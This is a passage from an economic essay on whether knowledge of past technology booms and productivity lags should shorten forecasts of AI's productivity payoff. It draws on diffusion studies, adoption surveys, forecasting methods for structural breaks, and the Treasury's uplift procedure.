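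In a third simulation, people again expect the boom, but the central bank ignores the change in the natural rate and waits until it sees inflation. Inflation then rises instead of falling, the economy overheats much more, and the bank eventually has to raise rates further than if it had acted at the start. A chairman who copied Greenspan's patience when people expected a boom could therefore end up with the higher rates he had hoped to avoid.

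### Waller's objections

On a panel with Goolsbee in May, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller doubted that people spend much more when they merely feel richer, and suggested two changes that might weaken the result.

People may have spending habits that they don't like to change quickly. When the Chicago Fed economists added such habits, with a strength within the usual range of estimates, spending rose more smoothly, but the results did not change significantly.

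Waller also pointed out that many households spend everything they earn and can't borrow against future income. The result held again when the economists had about a third of households live this way, which is a realistic share. It also held with both changes together, and even with 99 percent of households unable to borrow or save. The remaining households set the natural rate, because only they can respond to it. A result that depends on 1 percent of households may reflect the model's assumptions more than the American economy. The economists also concede that their findings might not hold if they added households whose wealth is tied up in things like houses, although they think the 99 percent test makes this less likely.

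Neither check deals with what people believe a productivity boom will do to them. In the model, everyone shares in the gains. A worker who expects AI to raise output and take their job has good reason to save more, which would lower the natural rate. In November, Warsh listed widespread job losses among the risks. The economists cite surveys in which typical economists, technology workers and members of the public all expect AI to raise productivity growth significantly within ten years. But those answers don't show how many people expect a pay rise, or have started spending more in anticipation.

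Goolsbee's argument depends only on people expecting AI to raise productivity, and would apply even if the gains never came. The falls in share prices therefore weaken his case for higher rates. Investors who have lost money and confidence will spend less ahead of any gains, and an economy that was behaving as it did in 1999 may start to behave more as it did in 2001.

### What knowledge has dampened and amplified

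Knowledge of past booms has clearly reduced only one of their features, overpricing, and it did so in laboratory markets where the same people traded repeatedly under the same conditions. AI investors have had no such practice. They face a new technology, new competitors and new ways of borrowing, which resemble the changes that brought laboratory bubbles back. Prices might have risen even higher without the memory of 2000, but the size of the fall is not evidence that investors were more careful this time.

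Knowing about past booms probably made people more willing to overbuild. Bezos and Zuckerberg both knew that earlier investors had lost money and still concluded that building was worthwhile. An investor who has learned that railways and fibre-optic cables outlived the companies that laid them may care less about avoiding a bubble than about surviving it. Expecting a boom may also have led households to spend in advance, as in the Chicago model, though the evidence for this comes from simulations and an analogy with 1999.

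It is not yet clear whether knowing about past booms has restrained borrowing. The cloud companies started with cash, as a student of the telecom crash would have advised, but later borrowed too. If they can repay their debts, shareholders will bear most of the losses. If they can't, lenders will also lose money, and Croucher warns that the damage would be much deeper. Other firms would then find it harder to raise money to retrain people and rebuild their processes, which could lengthen the productivity lag. But a crash could also shorten the lag by leaving behind cheap computing power, much as the telecom companies left behind cheap networks. The behaviour of investors therefore gives no clear reason to move the forecast of 2055 in either direction.

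## Do those who can study the pioneers move faster?

Investors have had only a few large booms to learn from, but countries and technologies offer a longer record. For two centuries, countries have been able to watch others industrialise first, and users of each new technology could look back at the last one. If studying pioneers helps, later countries should have grown faster and later technologies should have spread sooner. Both have happened on average, but learning is only one of several possible reasons.

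### Countries that industrialised late

Karl Marx wrote that an industrial country shows less developed ones a picture of their own future. In effect, he was forecasting from a reference class of one, England. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron agreed that Germany had broadly followed England's path, but argued that latecomers develop differently because another country has gone first. They can import the newest machines without working through earlier versions, and they have fewer owners of old machinery to object. They also find substitutes for what they lack. English factory owners had financed themselves largely from profits and private wealth, while German industry relied on large banks and Russian industry in the 1890s relied on the state.

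*Barriers to Riches* (2000), by Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott, measures how many years each country took to double its income after reaching 10 percent of 1985 American income per person. Countries that reached that level before 1950 took a median of 45 years, or growth of about 1.6 percent a year. Those that reached it after 1950 took a median of 15 years, or about 4.7 percent a year.

Much of that gain had little to do with studying anyone's history. A country that built railways in 1890 could buy locomotives that engineers had been improving for sixty years, and would have benefited even if none of its officials had read about English railways. Latecomers could also borrow from richer countries and sell to them. Crafts (2010), in *The Contribution of New Technology to Economic Growth*, notes that in South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan between 1960 and 1990, growth came more from additional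 capital per worker than from using labour and capital more efficiently. That took very heavy investment, which is hard even for a country that knows the precedents well.

The comparison with AI is also weaker than it looks, because today's leading firms, though latecomers to electricity and computers, are pioneers of AI. They can read about how factories took down their overhead shafts, but no economy has yet finished reorganising around AI for them to copy. The record of late industrialisers is a better guide to the firms and countries that will adopt AI second, once others have working methods to sell or imitate.

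### Latecomers that did not catch up

Parente and Prescott's figures leave out every country that never reached their starting threshold. The economist Lant Pritchett estimated that the gap between the richest and poorest countries grew about fivefold between 1870 and 1990, even as poor countries had more and more experience to learn from. Countries that had begun to develop often stalled too. By the World Bank's count, only 13 of the 101 economies that were middle-income in 1960 had become high-income by 2008.

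*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) examines when 15 major technologies reached 166 countries. Japan's rise before 1950 and the later rises of the East Asian "tigers" all coincided with large reductions in how far they lagged behind rich countries in adopting new technologies. So some latecomers did speed up, and this seems to have raised their incomes, since differences in when countries adopt technologies account for at least a quarter of the differences in income between them.

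Such cases are unusual, however. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next. Everyone may have become faster, but the countries that were slow to get telephones were generally slow to get computers. Whatever held them back lasted longer than any one technology. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) points to barriers to adoption and distortions in particular industries, such as rules or taxes that favour some producers over others, and studying the pioneers doesn't remove either.

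Practical help can raise productivity where general knowledge has not. The economist Nicholas Bloom and four co-authors ran an experiment in Indian textile plants, many of which lacked routines that factories elsewhere had used for decades, such as recording defects and tracking stock. They gave a randomly chosen group of plants five months of free advice from a consulting firm, and productivity in those plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, compared with the others. The owners could have studied the pioneers earlier, but many hadn't heard of the practices or doubted they would be profitable until consultants came to work on the factory floor.

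### New technologies arrive sooner

Comin and Hobijn measured the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. There is often no record of the arrival, so they inferred its date from the curve of later use. Use rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then more gently, so a curve that is still bending sharply points to a recent arrival. They found an average lag of 47 years. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy, and found an average lag of 41 years. They also estimated intensity, which is how much a country uses a technology after it arrives, adjusted for the country's income.

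| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag | Average intensity (advanced economies = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years | 74 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 81 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years | 76 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44 |
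| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135 |

The lag shrank by about two-thirds for each century later that a technology was invented. The reduction was about 70 percent in developing economies and half in advanced ones, so latecomers gained more, as Gerschenkron would have expected.

Some of the fall comes from how the researchers chose each technology's start date. They date solar power from a laboratory cell and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, even though people were driving electric cars in the 1890s, but they date mobile networks from the first public or commercial service. 4G was also an upgrade for companies that already had masts, licences and customers. The data end in 2023, so a thirty-year wait for 4G cannot yet appear in them. The paper's summary gives a lag of 15 years for technologies since 2000, but the only two in the sample are 3G and 4G, whose average lags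 are seven and two years.

Even if the fall is real, it doesn't look like the result of people studying earlier technologies. Comin and Hobijn found that adoption sped up throughout the two centuries, starting long before anyone had written about the productivity lag. Solar power and electric cars were expensive for decades and spread slowly, which we wouldn't expect if societies had become better at adopting technology in general. In Fink and colleagues' data, differences between technologies account on their own for 58 percent of the variation in lags, about twice the 28 percent for differences between countries.

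Early arrival also doesn't guarantee heavy use. Developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones (53 percent by one of Fink and colleagues' calculations and 44 percent by another). The internet reached countries after six years on average, but its average intensity is only 44 percent. The figure for 4G is 135 percent, but it is based on the number of people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it, so it doesn't show that poorer countries use 4G more.

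### Crafts's comparison

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), Crafts compared what steam, electricity and computing each added to growth, and concluded that computing's contribution was already fairly large before 1995. His 2010 paper updates the comparison with steam. By the late 1980s, computing was adding nearly twice as much to yearly growth as steam had at its peak. By 2006, computing had raised output per worker by about as much in total as steam did in the 150 years to 1910.

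Crafts inferred that "society is getting better at exploiting" such technologies, and people who expect AI to pay off faster than electricity have relied on that inference. He suggested four reasons for the improvement: more education, better science, better capital markets, and more public support for research. He did not list the study of earlier technologies. Growth accounting could not have detected such study, because it doesn't measure what a technology's users knew.

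His figures also suggest a simpler explanation. The cost of steam power fell by about seven-eighths between 1760 and 1910. The cost of computing fell by about half every year between 1950 and 2005, or about seven-eighths every three years. A mill owner in 1800 who knew how steam would turn out would still have had to wait for an engine that burned less coal.

American statisticians also adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody did to the same extent for steam engines. Crafts estimated that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points to computing's contribution of 0.68 points a year in 1974–90. Without it, computing's lead over steam would be smaller but would not disappear.

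He did not think the improvement would prevent a lag with AI. The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* quoted him in 2021 as saying that AI may well have one too.

### How fast AI is spreading

Since 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans about whether they use generative AI. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares the results with those of older surveys about computers and the internet. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, a company that sells services to AI developers. They count years from each technology's first usable product, which they take to be the Apple II and its rivals in 1977, the commercial internet in 1995, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in 2019.

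| Years since first usable product | Workers using a computer at work | Workers using the internet at work | Workers using generative AI for their job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | 16% | |
| 5 | | 26% | 33% |
| 6 | | 42% | |
| 7 | 25% | | 45% |
| 12 | 37% | | |
| 16 | 46% | | |

By this measure, AI has spread at work about as fast as the internet and much faster than the personal computer. After five or six years, 39 to 45 percent of adults were using AI at home. Internet access took about five years to reach that share of households, personal computers took 22, and electricity took 26.

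However, the result depends on the starting date. Shops sold the Apple II to the public, while GPT-2 was a research model that few people outside the field tried. Measured from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI reached 45 percent of workers in about three and a half years, while the internet had reached only 26 percent after five. Appel and colleagues use a later starting date and say that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that took the internet about five.

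Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than their employees. In September 2023, 3.7 percent of American employers told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, and by October 2025 the share was 10 percent. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the share to 17 percent, and by October 2026 it was 24 percent. Because the wording changed, the rise from 10 to 24 percent overstates how much adoption grew.

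All these surveys count a person who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as one who works with it all day. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The share of work tasks done with AI's help is a better measure of intensity. It was 5.7 percent at the end of 2025, almost seven years after GPT-2. Esposito and Zhang count electricity's spread from 1896, when a power line from Niagara Falls opened. Eight years later, electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a share of tasks and the other a share of horsepower, but AI's lead over electricity largely disappears when measured by intensity of use.

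### Conflicting readings of productivity

If AI were already past its productivity lag, growth in output per hour should show it. The Chicago Fed, Carollo and colleagues, and the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, each assessed the American figures in 2026 and interpreted them differently.

| Source | What it looks at | Reading |
|---|---|---|
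| Chicago Fed | Average growth of output per hour, 2023–26 | 2.5% a year, against 1.1% in 2011–19 |
| Carollo and colleagues | Research on AI and productivity up to about June 2026 | AI's effect is small so far, and most of the pickup began before generative AI spread |
| Frey | One year's growth, adjusted for the business cycle | 0.2% |

These readings conflict less than they seem to. The Chicago Fed averages growth over more than three years and does not adjust for the business cycle. Frey, like Luck, uses a Federal Reserve measure that does, but his figure covers a single year, and one year of such data can easily mislead. Growth could have been strong since 2023 and weak in the latest year. The Chicago economists also do not claim that AI caused the faster growth, which they say began soon after ChatGPT's release, "perhaps coincidently".

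A rough calculation supports the Board's economists. Output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year for three years instead of 1.1 percent, so at the end of 2025 it was about 4.2 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. AI was then helping with 5.7 percent of tasks. A large study of customer support that Frey cites found a 14 percent gain in productivity. The same gain on all the tasks AI was helping with would raise output per hour by 0.8 percent, and even a 30 percent gain would raise it by only 1.7 percent. So the use of AI at work probably explains less than half of the pickup in growth, and perhaps less than a fifth.

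Rapid adoption has therefore not yet shortened the productivity lag by any amount visible in the national figures. Carollo and colleagues think it likely that AI will have large and lasting effects, and that most of the transition is still ahead.

### Why AI might spread faster

WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) lists four things that set the speed of diffusion: the technology's traits, the flow of information, users' capacity to absorb it, and government policy. Knowledge of past cases is at most a small part of information flow and users' capacity, so AI spreading faster than the personal computer did would not by itself show that managers sped it up by studying the personal computer.

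Cheaper products are one alternative explanation. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year. But price may not be what holds businesses back. Appel and colleagues found that companies using Claude through Anthropic's API were not very sensitive to cost, and that the most common tasks tended to be the more expensive ones. They concluded that the model's capabilities matter more than cost.

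People probably tried AI so quickly mainly because it ran on existing networks, so a new user of ChatGPT in 2022 needed only a browser. Appel and colleagues attribute AI's rapid adoption partly to these networks and partly to its ease of use, since people can type or speak to it without training.

Buyers are also much richer than they were in 1900 or 1977. Across countries, use of Claude rises strongly with income. But rich countries also have more office jobs, better internet connections and more programmers, so income may be a proxy for all of these.

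Finally, as critics of Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, AI may help install itself, for example by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records.

Almost all of these explanations predict that people will try AI quickly. They differ more on how soon firms reorganise, so researchers would have to measure more than first use to tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | Evidence so far |
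|---|---|---|
| Learning from earlier technologies | Managers who know the history redesign work sooner than similar managers with the same AI tools | Nobody has made the comparison |
| Cheaper products | Use jumps when prices fall | Fits solar power and electric cars; weak among Claude's business customers |
| Existing networks | People try AI quickly, but firms reorganise no faster than before | Fits wide personal use and light use by firms |
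| Richer buyers | Use follows income, even among people with similar jobs and connections | Strong link across countries, without separating income from jobs |
| AI that helps install itself | The time from purchase to a redesigned process falls with each better model, and firms need fewer specialists | Nobody has published a suitable series |

The learning explanation is the easiest to test directly. Researchers could recruit a few hundred firms buying the same AI system and give a random half of their managers a short course on how factories and offices reorganised in the past. They could record how long each firm takes to change its procedures and compare output per hour after two or three years. A third group could receive practical advice, as the Indian textile plants did. If practical advice worked and the history course did not, managers' knowledge of how factories adopted electricity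 would be a poor reason to shorten a forecast.

### Slow checks or faster installation

Frey expects AI to raise productivity by less than computers did, because of what he calls the verification tax. A spreadsheet may contain wrong inputs, but it does not invent arithmetic. An AI system can produce a fluent answer that is false, so whoever is accountable for the result has to check it:

net time saved = time saved on the draft − time spent checking it

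Suppose AI cuts the time a lawyer needs to write a court filing from ten hours to one. If checking the draft takes four hours, the lawyer saves five. If it takes ten, because the lawyer has to reconstruct every citation and argument, the lawyer loses an hour. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for invented citations that opposing lawyers had found in one of its bankruptcy filings. Frey also warns that firms that hire fewer junior staff will later run short of people who can check the work.

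The tax varies greatly between tasks. AI helped with customer support, where answers are standardised and easy to judge, and it helped novices most. In a trial, AI tools made experienced programmers about 19 percent slower on their own projects, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. That trial used the tools of early 2025, and models have improved so much since that its result is a poor guide to programming now. Better models make fewer mistakes, and in programming a computer can run many of the tests. But Frey's point about accountability doesn't depend on the error rate alone. Courts, insurers and regulators have to decide what counts as an adequate check, and they move more slowly than the companies releasing new models.

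The opposite case starts from Anton Korinek's suggestion that AI could speed up its own diffusion by taking over from the skilled workers who used to figure out how to apply a new technology. Appel and colleagues connect this with a 1966 article by Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps, who had argued that education helps an economy put new technology to use. Their model can be written as:

growth of technology in use = *c* × (*T* − *A*) ÷ *A*

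Here *T* is the best technology available, *A* is the technology that firms use, and *c* is their capacity to absorb it. The formula accounts for both outcomes seen among late industrialisers. A country far behind the leaders can grow fast because it has a large gap to exploit, but it will stay where it is if its *c* is close to zero.

When the best technology improves at a steady rate *g*, the technology in use eventually improves at the same rate, and the gap settles at *g* ÷ *c*. Suppose *g* is 10 percent a year and *c* is 0.2. The best technology is then 50 percent better than what firms use, so they are about four years behind. If AI doubles *c*, the gap shrinks to 25 percent, or about two years. But AI may also speed up research. If *g* doubles as well, the gap returns to 50 percent, though firms are still only about two years behind because the best technology now improves twice as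 fast.

Korinek's argument and Frey's both apply when an organisation installs AI. An AI system can propose a new way for a hospital to handle prescriptions, but someone at the hospital has to make sure it is safe, so the verification tax applies to the reorganisation as well as the daily work. AI systems also need information that many firms have never organised. Appel and colleagues found that complex uses depend on giving the model the right background material, and suggest that some firms will first have to pay for better data and gather what their staff know. AI could sort some of this information, but it can't retrieve knowledge that nobody has written down.

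Payroll records give some evidence that these bottlenecks are not being removed very quickly. In Esposito and Zhang's model, where existing businesses need time to expand, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent at once if AI suddenly becomes 50 percent more efficient. American data to March 2026 show no such fall, and industries more exposed to AI did no worse than others. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours in the model dip by only about 0.2 percent, too little to notice. Esposito and Zhang concede that the data would look the same if AI had had no effect on employment.

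New firms may get around the bottlenecks that hold back old ones. Like Gerschenkron's latecomers, they have no old procedures to take apart and no department heads who stand to lose staff. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies in which 10 to 20 percent more businesses started up in industries where AI can do more of the founding work. So far these firms have not noticeably changed employment. In the computer era, new firms added an average of 2.8 million American jobs a year between 1982 and 1998, while existing firms shed about 1 million a year. New firms supply much of the growth in jobs at any time, so computers may not have been the cause. Even with that growth, firms founded in 1978 or later took twenty years to reach 42 percent of private payrolls.

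## How should a forecaster adjust the forecast?

No standard procedure exists for adjusting a reference-class forecast when the actors have studied the reference class. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to account for how forecasts affect what they predict, but their discussion doesn't include a method. The closest established tools come from economists who forecast after sudden changes, companies that overrule their own sales forecasts, and the British Treasury.

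### When the pattern has already changed

A structural break is an abrupt, lasting change in how an economy behaves. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) explains why breaks harm forecasts so much. Many forecasting models assume that growth or unemployment will return to its usual average after a shock. If the average itself has moved, the model keeps forecasting a return to the old one, so its errors are repeatedly in the same direction.

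A common remedy is an intercept correction, in which the forecaster adds the latest error to the next forecast. If a model forecast growth of 2 percent and the economy shrank by 1 percent, the forecaster subtracts three percentage points from the model's next forecast. This helps if the average has moved, but if the error was due to chance, it spoils a forecast that might otherwise have been right.

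Castle and colleagues tested the correction on British data. Between 2008 and mid-2011, it reduced the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of a simple model of annual growth from 1.65 percentage points to 0.98. For unemployment between 2009 and 2014, when there was no break, the correction made all four models they tried it on less accurate, raising the typical error of one from 0.90 points to 1.10. They compare such corrections to insurance because they make forecasts somewhat less accurate in normal times but more accurate after a break.

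Someone forecasting AI's productivity lag can't use an intercept correction, because it requires a recent forecast error and nobody will know the error until the lag is over. Forecasting the break in advance is harder still. The forecaster would need to know what causes such breaks, get data on the cause in time, and have a model that forecasts the break from that data accurately enough to be useful. Knowledge of how factories adopted electricity might cause a break, and we can see that knowledge spreading, but no model estimates how many years it would add to or subtract from the lag.

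Hendry and Mizon (2001), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts*, accept that no method can protect a forecast against an unexpected break that comes after publication. But they suggest that a forecaster who knows a change is coming, such as a new tax, start with a forecast that ignores it and add a separate estimate of its effect. The estimate helps as long as it goes in the right direction and is less than double the true effect.

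Suppose the base forecast is otherwise right and people's knowledge of history will shorten the lag by five years. Without an adjustment, the forecast is off by five years. Adjusting by three years leaves an error of two, and adjusting by nine leaves an error of four, so either improves the forecast. Adjusting by 12 leaves an error of seven and makes it worse. An adjustment helps only if the true reduction is more than half its size, which favours small adjustments when nobody knows the true effect. Taking four years off the lag helps if the true reduction is more than two years, while taking off 19 helps only if it is more than nine and a half.

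### How much old evidence to keep

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that it can be better to keep some of the data from before a break, which forecasters usually discard. Old data pull the forecast towards the old pattern, but having more data also makes the forecast less sensitive to chance.

For example, suppose productivity lags averaged 40 years before people learned the history and 36 years afterwards, and that individual lags typically differ from the average by ten years. A forecaster who estimates the new average from two recent cases will typically be off by about 7.1 years. Adding two old cases reduces the error to 5.4 years, even though the old lags were longer on average. If the new average had fallen to 20 years instead, adding the old cases would raise the error to 11.2 years.

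Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data are most worth keeping when the break is small, when few observations have come in since, and when outcomes have become more variable. A forecaster of AI adoption should keep the old cases because there are no newer ones to use. No economy has finished adopting a general-purpose technology since the full history of the computer lag became available.

When the date and size of a break are uncertain, one suggestion is to average forecasts made from different stretches of data. Averaging seldom gives the best forecast, but it protects against choosing the worst. In the British tests, an average of all the methods came fifth out of 13 for both annual growth and unemployment. Its typical error for growth was 1.16 points, compared with 2.62 for the worst method.

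Forecasters can pool reference classes for the same reason. According to the UK government's 2020 update of its transport uplifts, the average cost overrun was 39 percent for 18 British rail projects and 30 percent for 355 rail projects worldwide. A British planner has to decide which group is the better guide. The update recommends pooling the cases, then testing whether particular types of project differ, and says 20 to 30 similar projects are enough to be useful. It also says forecasts are most accurate when planners combine the record of past projects with a detailed estimate for their own project.

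Pooling helps less with the productivity lag. Counting the lag from 2012 puts the date for AI at 2055, and counting from 2022 puts it at 2065. Both dates are based on the same three technologies, so averaging them adds no evidence.

### What happens when people overrule a forecast

Many companies forecast sales with software and let staff change the results. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 such forecasts at four companies. Staff changed about three-quarters of them. At three of the companies, the changes lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points.

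Large changes to a forecast helped most, probably because people made them only when they had solid information, such as news of a lost customer. Small changes made little difference. Lowering the forecast helped much more than raising it, and over a third of the increases should have been decreases. If the three companies had banned increases, their adjustments would have lowered the average error by more than 20 points.

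The fourth company, a national retailer, doubled its average error from 32 to 65 percent when it increased its forecasts, because its staff were estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand and calling that a forecast. To avoid the same confusion, anyone who adjusts the productivity lag should say whether the new date is the most likely one or a cautious one for planning.

Later evidence is no more encouraging. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. They found little sign that staff made good use of information the software lacked, and staff often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

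Sales staff are too optimistic when they raise a forecast. For the productivity lag, the optimistic adjustment is to shorten it, which brings AI's benefits forward, so this record is a reason to be most careful about adjustments in that direction. Sales staff also make these mistakes even though they learn fairly soon whether they were right, while someone who adjusts the productivity lag may wait decades to find out.

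### The Treasury's formula

The closest official procedure is in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which tells British officials how to reduce an uplift when a project team has dealt with some of the usual causes of overruns. Officials start with the full uplift for that type of project. They then look up how much each cause contributes to it and judge how far the team has removed that cause, on a scale from 0 to 1:

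remaining uplift = full uplift × (1 − sum of each cause's share × the degree to which the team has removed it)

The Treasury's example is a specialist hospital with an estimated cost of £100 million and a full uplift of 51 percent. The team has completely dealt with four causes, including poor contractors and a complex design, which together account for 15 percent of the uplift. It has also removed 40 percent of the problems with the business case, which account for another 23 percent. This cuts the uplift by about 24 percent, from 51 percent to 39, and the budget falls from £151 million to £139 million, plus £0.89 million for removing the causes.

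HM Treasury wants clear evidence that the team has removed a cause, and independent verification, before officials reduce the uplift. Its newer *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* keeps this principle in an example where a team spends £10 million to prevent a £30 million risk and the uplift falls from £66 million to £36 million.

The productivity lag is harder to treat this way for two reasons. Nobody has worked out how many years each cause added to the lag for electricity or computers, whereas the Treasury took its list of causes from a study of finished projects. The forecaster also has to guess how managers will act on what they know, whereas the hospital's team had already acted.

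### An adjustment for the productivity lag

The procedure below applies the Treasury's reasoning to knowledge of history. It is an untested illustration, and most of its inputs are guesses.

The forecaster first splits the lag into its causes, then asks whether people know about each cause, would gain by removing it, and can remove it without waiting for others.

| Cause of delay | Do people know about it? | Would they gain by removing it? | Can they act alone? | Could knowledge shorten it? |
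|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is still costly or unreliable | Yes | Yes | Only the companies that make it | Little |
| Old equipment still works | Yes | Often not until it wears out | Yes | Little |
| Firms haven't worked out how to reorganise | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Yes, within their own operations | Yes |
| Some managers and staff would lose from change | Yes | The firm would, but they wouldn't | Only someone with authority over them | Partly |
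| Customers, courts and regulators have to adapt | Yes | Some would | No | Little |

The variable *s* is the share of the lag that knowledge could shorten. If failure to work out how to reorganise and some of the internal resistance together made up half the lag, *s* would be 0.5.

Adjustments for differences between the technologies belong in the base forecast, not in *s*. For example, AI's lag may be shorter because it uses existing computers, but that would be so even if no manager had heard of the dynamo. A forecaster who shortens the lag because AI is spreading quickly, then shortens it again because managers know the history, may count the same years twice.

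The forecaster next estimates *k*, the share of today's useful knowledge that earlier users of such technologies lacked. For a forecast based on the electricity lag, *k* should be close to 1. It should be lower for one based on the computer lag, because that lag already reflects what managers knew in the 1990s. For an average of the two lags, 0.6 is a plausible compromise.

The last input is the response, *r*, which is how far people shorten the delay when they have new knowledge and can use it. The forecaster should take *r* from cases where someone has measured it. The best-measured figure is 0.32, McLean and Pontiff's estimate for investors who read about stock-market predictors. It is only a stand-in for a figure about firms, and probably too high. For construction planners with no rule forcing them to act, *r* was about zero.

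If *L* is the historical lag, then:

adjusted lag = *L* × (1 − *s* × *k* × *r*)

The lags for electricity and computers average 40 years, which gives a date of 2052 when counted from 2012. With *s* = 0.5, *k* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.32, the lag falls by 9.6 percent to about 36 years, and the date becomes 2048. With *s* = 0.8, *k* = 1 and *r* = 0.6, the lag falls by 48 percent to about 21 years, and the date becomes 2033. The base forecast of 2055 uses a lag of 43 years, and the same two sets of inputs change it to 2051 and 2034.

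The more optimistic inputs are hard to defend together. A forecaster who sets *k* at 1 ignores everything computer buyers knew. Setting *r* at 0.6 is like attributing the whole 58 percent fall in stock-market profits after publication to readers, even though part of that fall came from luck in the original studies.

| Change to the cautious inputs | Adjusted lag |
|---|---|
| None (*L* = 40, *s* = 0.5, *k* = 0.6, *r* = 0.32) | 36 years |
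| *s* = 0.8 | 34 years |
| *k* = 1 | 34 years |
| *r* = 0.6 | 33 years |
| *s*, *k* and *r* all raised | 21 years |
| *r* = 0, as in construction without a rule | 40 years |
| *L* = 21, the shortest count for electricity | 19 years |
| *L* = 80, steam's lag | 72 years |

The historical lag, *L*, affects the result most by far. It could be anything from 21 to 80 years, depending on how the forecaster counts and which technology they use, which gives a result of 19 to 72 years. Of the three inputs about knowledge, the response has the largest effect, though only by about a year. It is also the only one of the three that anyone has measured, and only in another field. Because the three inputs are multiplied together, a forecaster who is optimistic about all of them gets a reduction five times as large as a cautious forecaster does.

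The formula covers people who react to the history. If many of them will also read the forecast, the forecaster has to look for a consistent forecast, one that is still correct after they react to it.

### Reactions that make the lag longer

So far the formula only allows for people shortening the lag, but they may also lengthen it. Some firms may wait for rivals to go first, and managers who expect a long lag may see no need to hurry.

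Let *p* be the probability that reactions lengthen the lag overall, and *b* the proportion they add if they do:

expected lag = (1 − *p*) × *L* × (1 − *s* × *k* × *r*) + *p* × *L* × (1 + *b*)

If there is a one in four chance that reactions add 10 percent, the cautious inputs give 0.75 × 36.2 + 0.25 × 44, or about 38 years. This cuts the adjustment from nearly four years to about two. With a 49 percent chance, the adjustment disappears. The one in four chance is a guess, and no study of technology adoption provides a better number.

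The forecaster also has to widen the range, because the adjustment adds several uncertain numbers. Moving the early end earlier and the late end later makes more sense than multiplying every historical lag by the same factor, which would narrow the range. A 9.6 percent reduction, for example, would shrink the span of the lags from 59 years (21 to 80) to 53. With the cautious inputs, the early end moves from about 2035 to the early 2030s. If reactions add 10 percent to steam's lag, the late end moves from 2092 to 2100. With the optimistic inputs, the shortest lag falls to 11 years, which would put the early end at 2023.

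Moving the central date by two to four years is a small change compared with a range of nearly seventy years, and similarly small changes made little difference to sales forecasts.

### The "this time is different" objection

*This Time Is Different*, the 2009 history of financial crises by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, is named after what people tend to believe before each crisis. Reference-class forecasting is meant to keep that belief out of forecasts. A critic could say that a forecaster who shortens the lag because today's managers have read about electricity is relying on the same belief.

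Flyvbjerg addressed a similar argument in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004), when he helped design Britain's uplifts. Some people might argue that uplifts should be lower because planners were getting better at managing risk. He replied that officials should generally reduce the uplifts only when finished projects showed that overruns were falling. Otherwise optimism would probably return and the exercise would be largely wasted. He allowed exceptions for single projects whose planners could show that the budget already covered the risks, for example by assuming a higher cost per mile than similar projects had.

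Under Flyvbjerg's general rule, a forecaster should not yet shorten AI's lag at all, because no finished case shows that knowledge shortened a productivity lag. But a forecaster can base an adjustment on how people responded in other fields, rather than on a hopeful story about AI, and publish the unadjusted date next to the adjusted one. Someone with nothing to gain from an early date can choose *s* and *k* before seeing the result, and write down the reasons. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording the reasons for every adjustment, though none of the four companies they studied did this well. These precautions limit wishful thinking, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about *s* and *k*.

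Keeping the lag at 40 years also requires an assumption, either that new knowledge has no effect or that helpful and harmful reactions cancel out exactly. When something has changed, forecasts based on old averages can have large errors. In Castle and colleagues' tests, the simple model's uncorrected forecasts of British growth were too high by 1.1 points on average, and the intercept correction removed most of that error.

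Their unemployment forecasts show why an obvious change in the economy isn't always a reason to adjust. British output fell by 6 percent in 2008–09, and a model based on output growth predicted a large rise in unemployment, but unemployment rose only from 5.5 percent to 8. A model based on the gap between real interest rates and economic growth forecast this well, because the Bank of England had cut interest rates sharply and the old relationship between that gap and unemployment still held.

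The strength of both objections therefore depends mainly on *s*. If ignorance caused little of the lag, the critic of adjustment is nearly right, no matter how thoroughly today's managers have studied the reference class.

### Early signs

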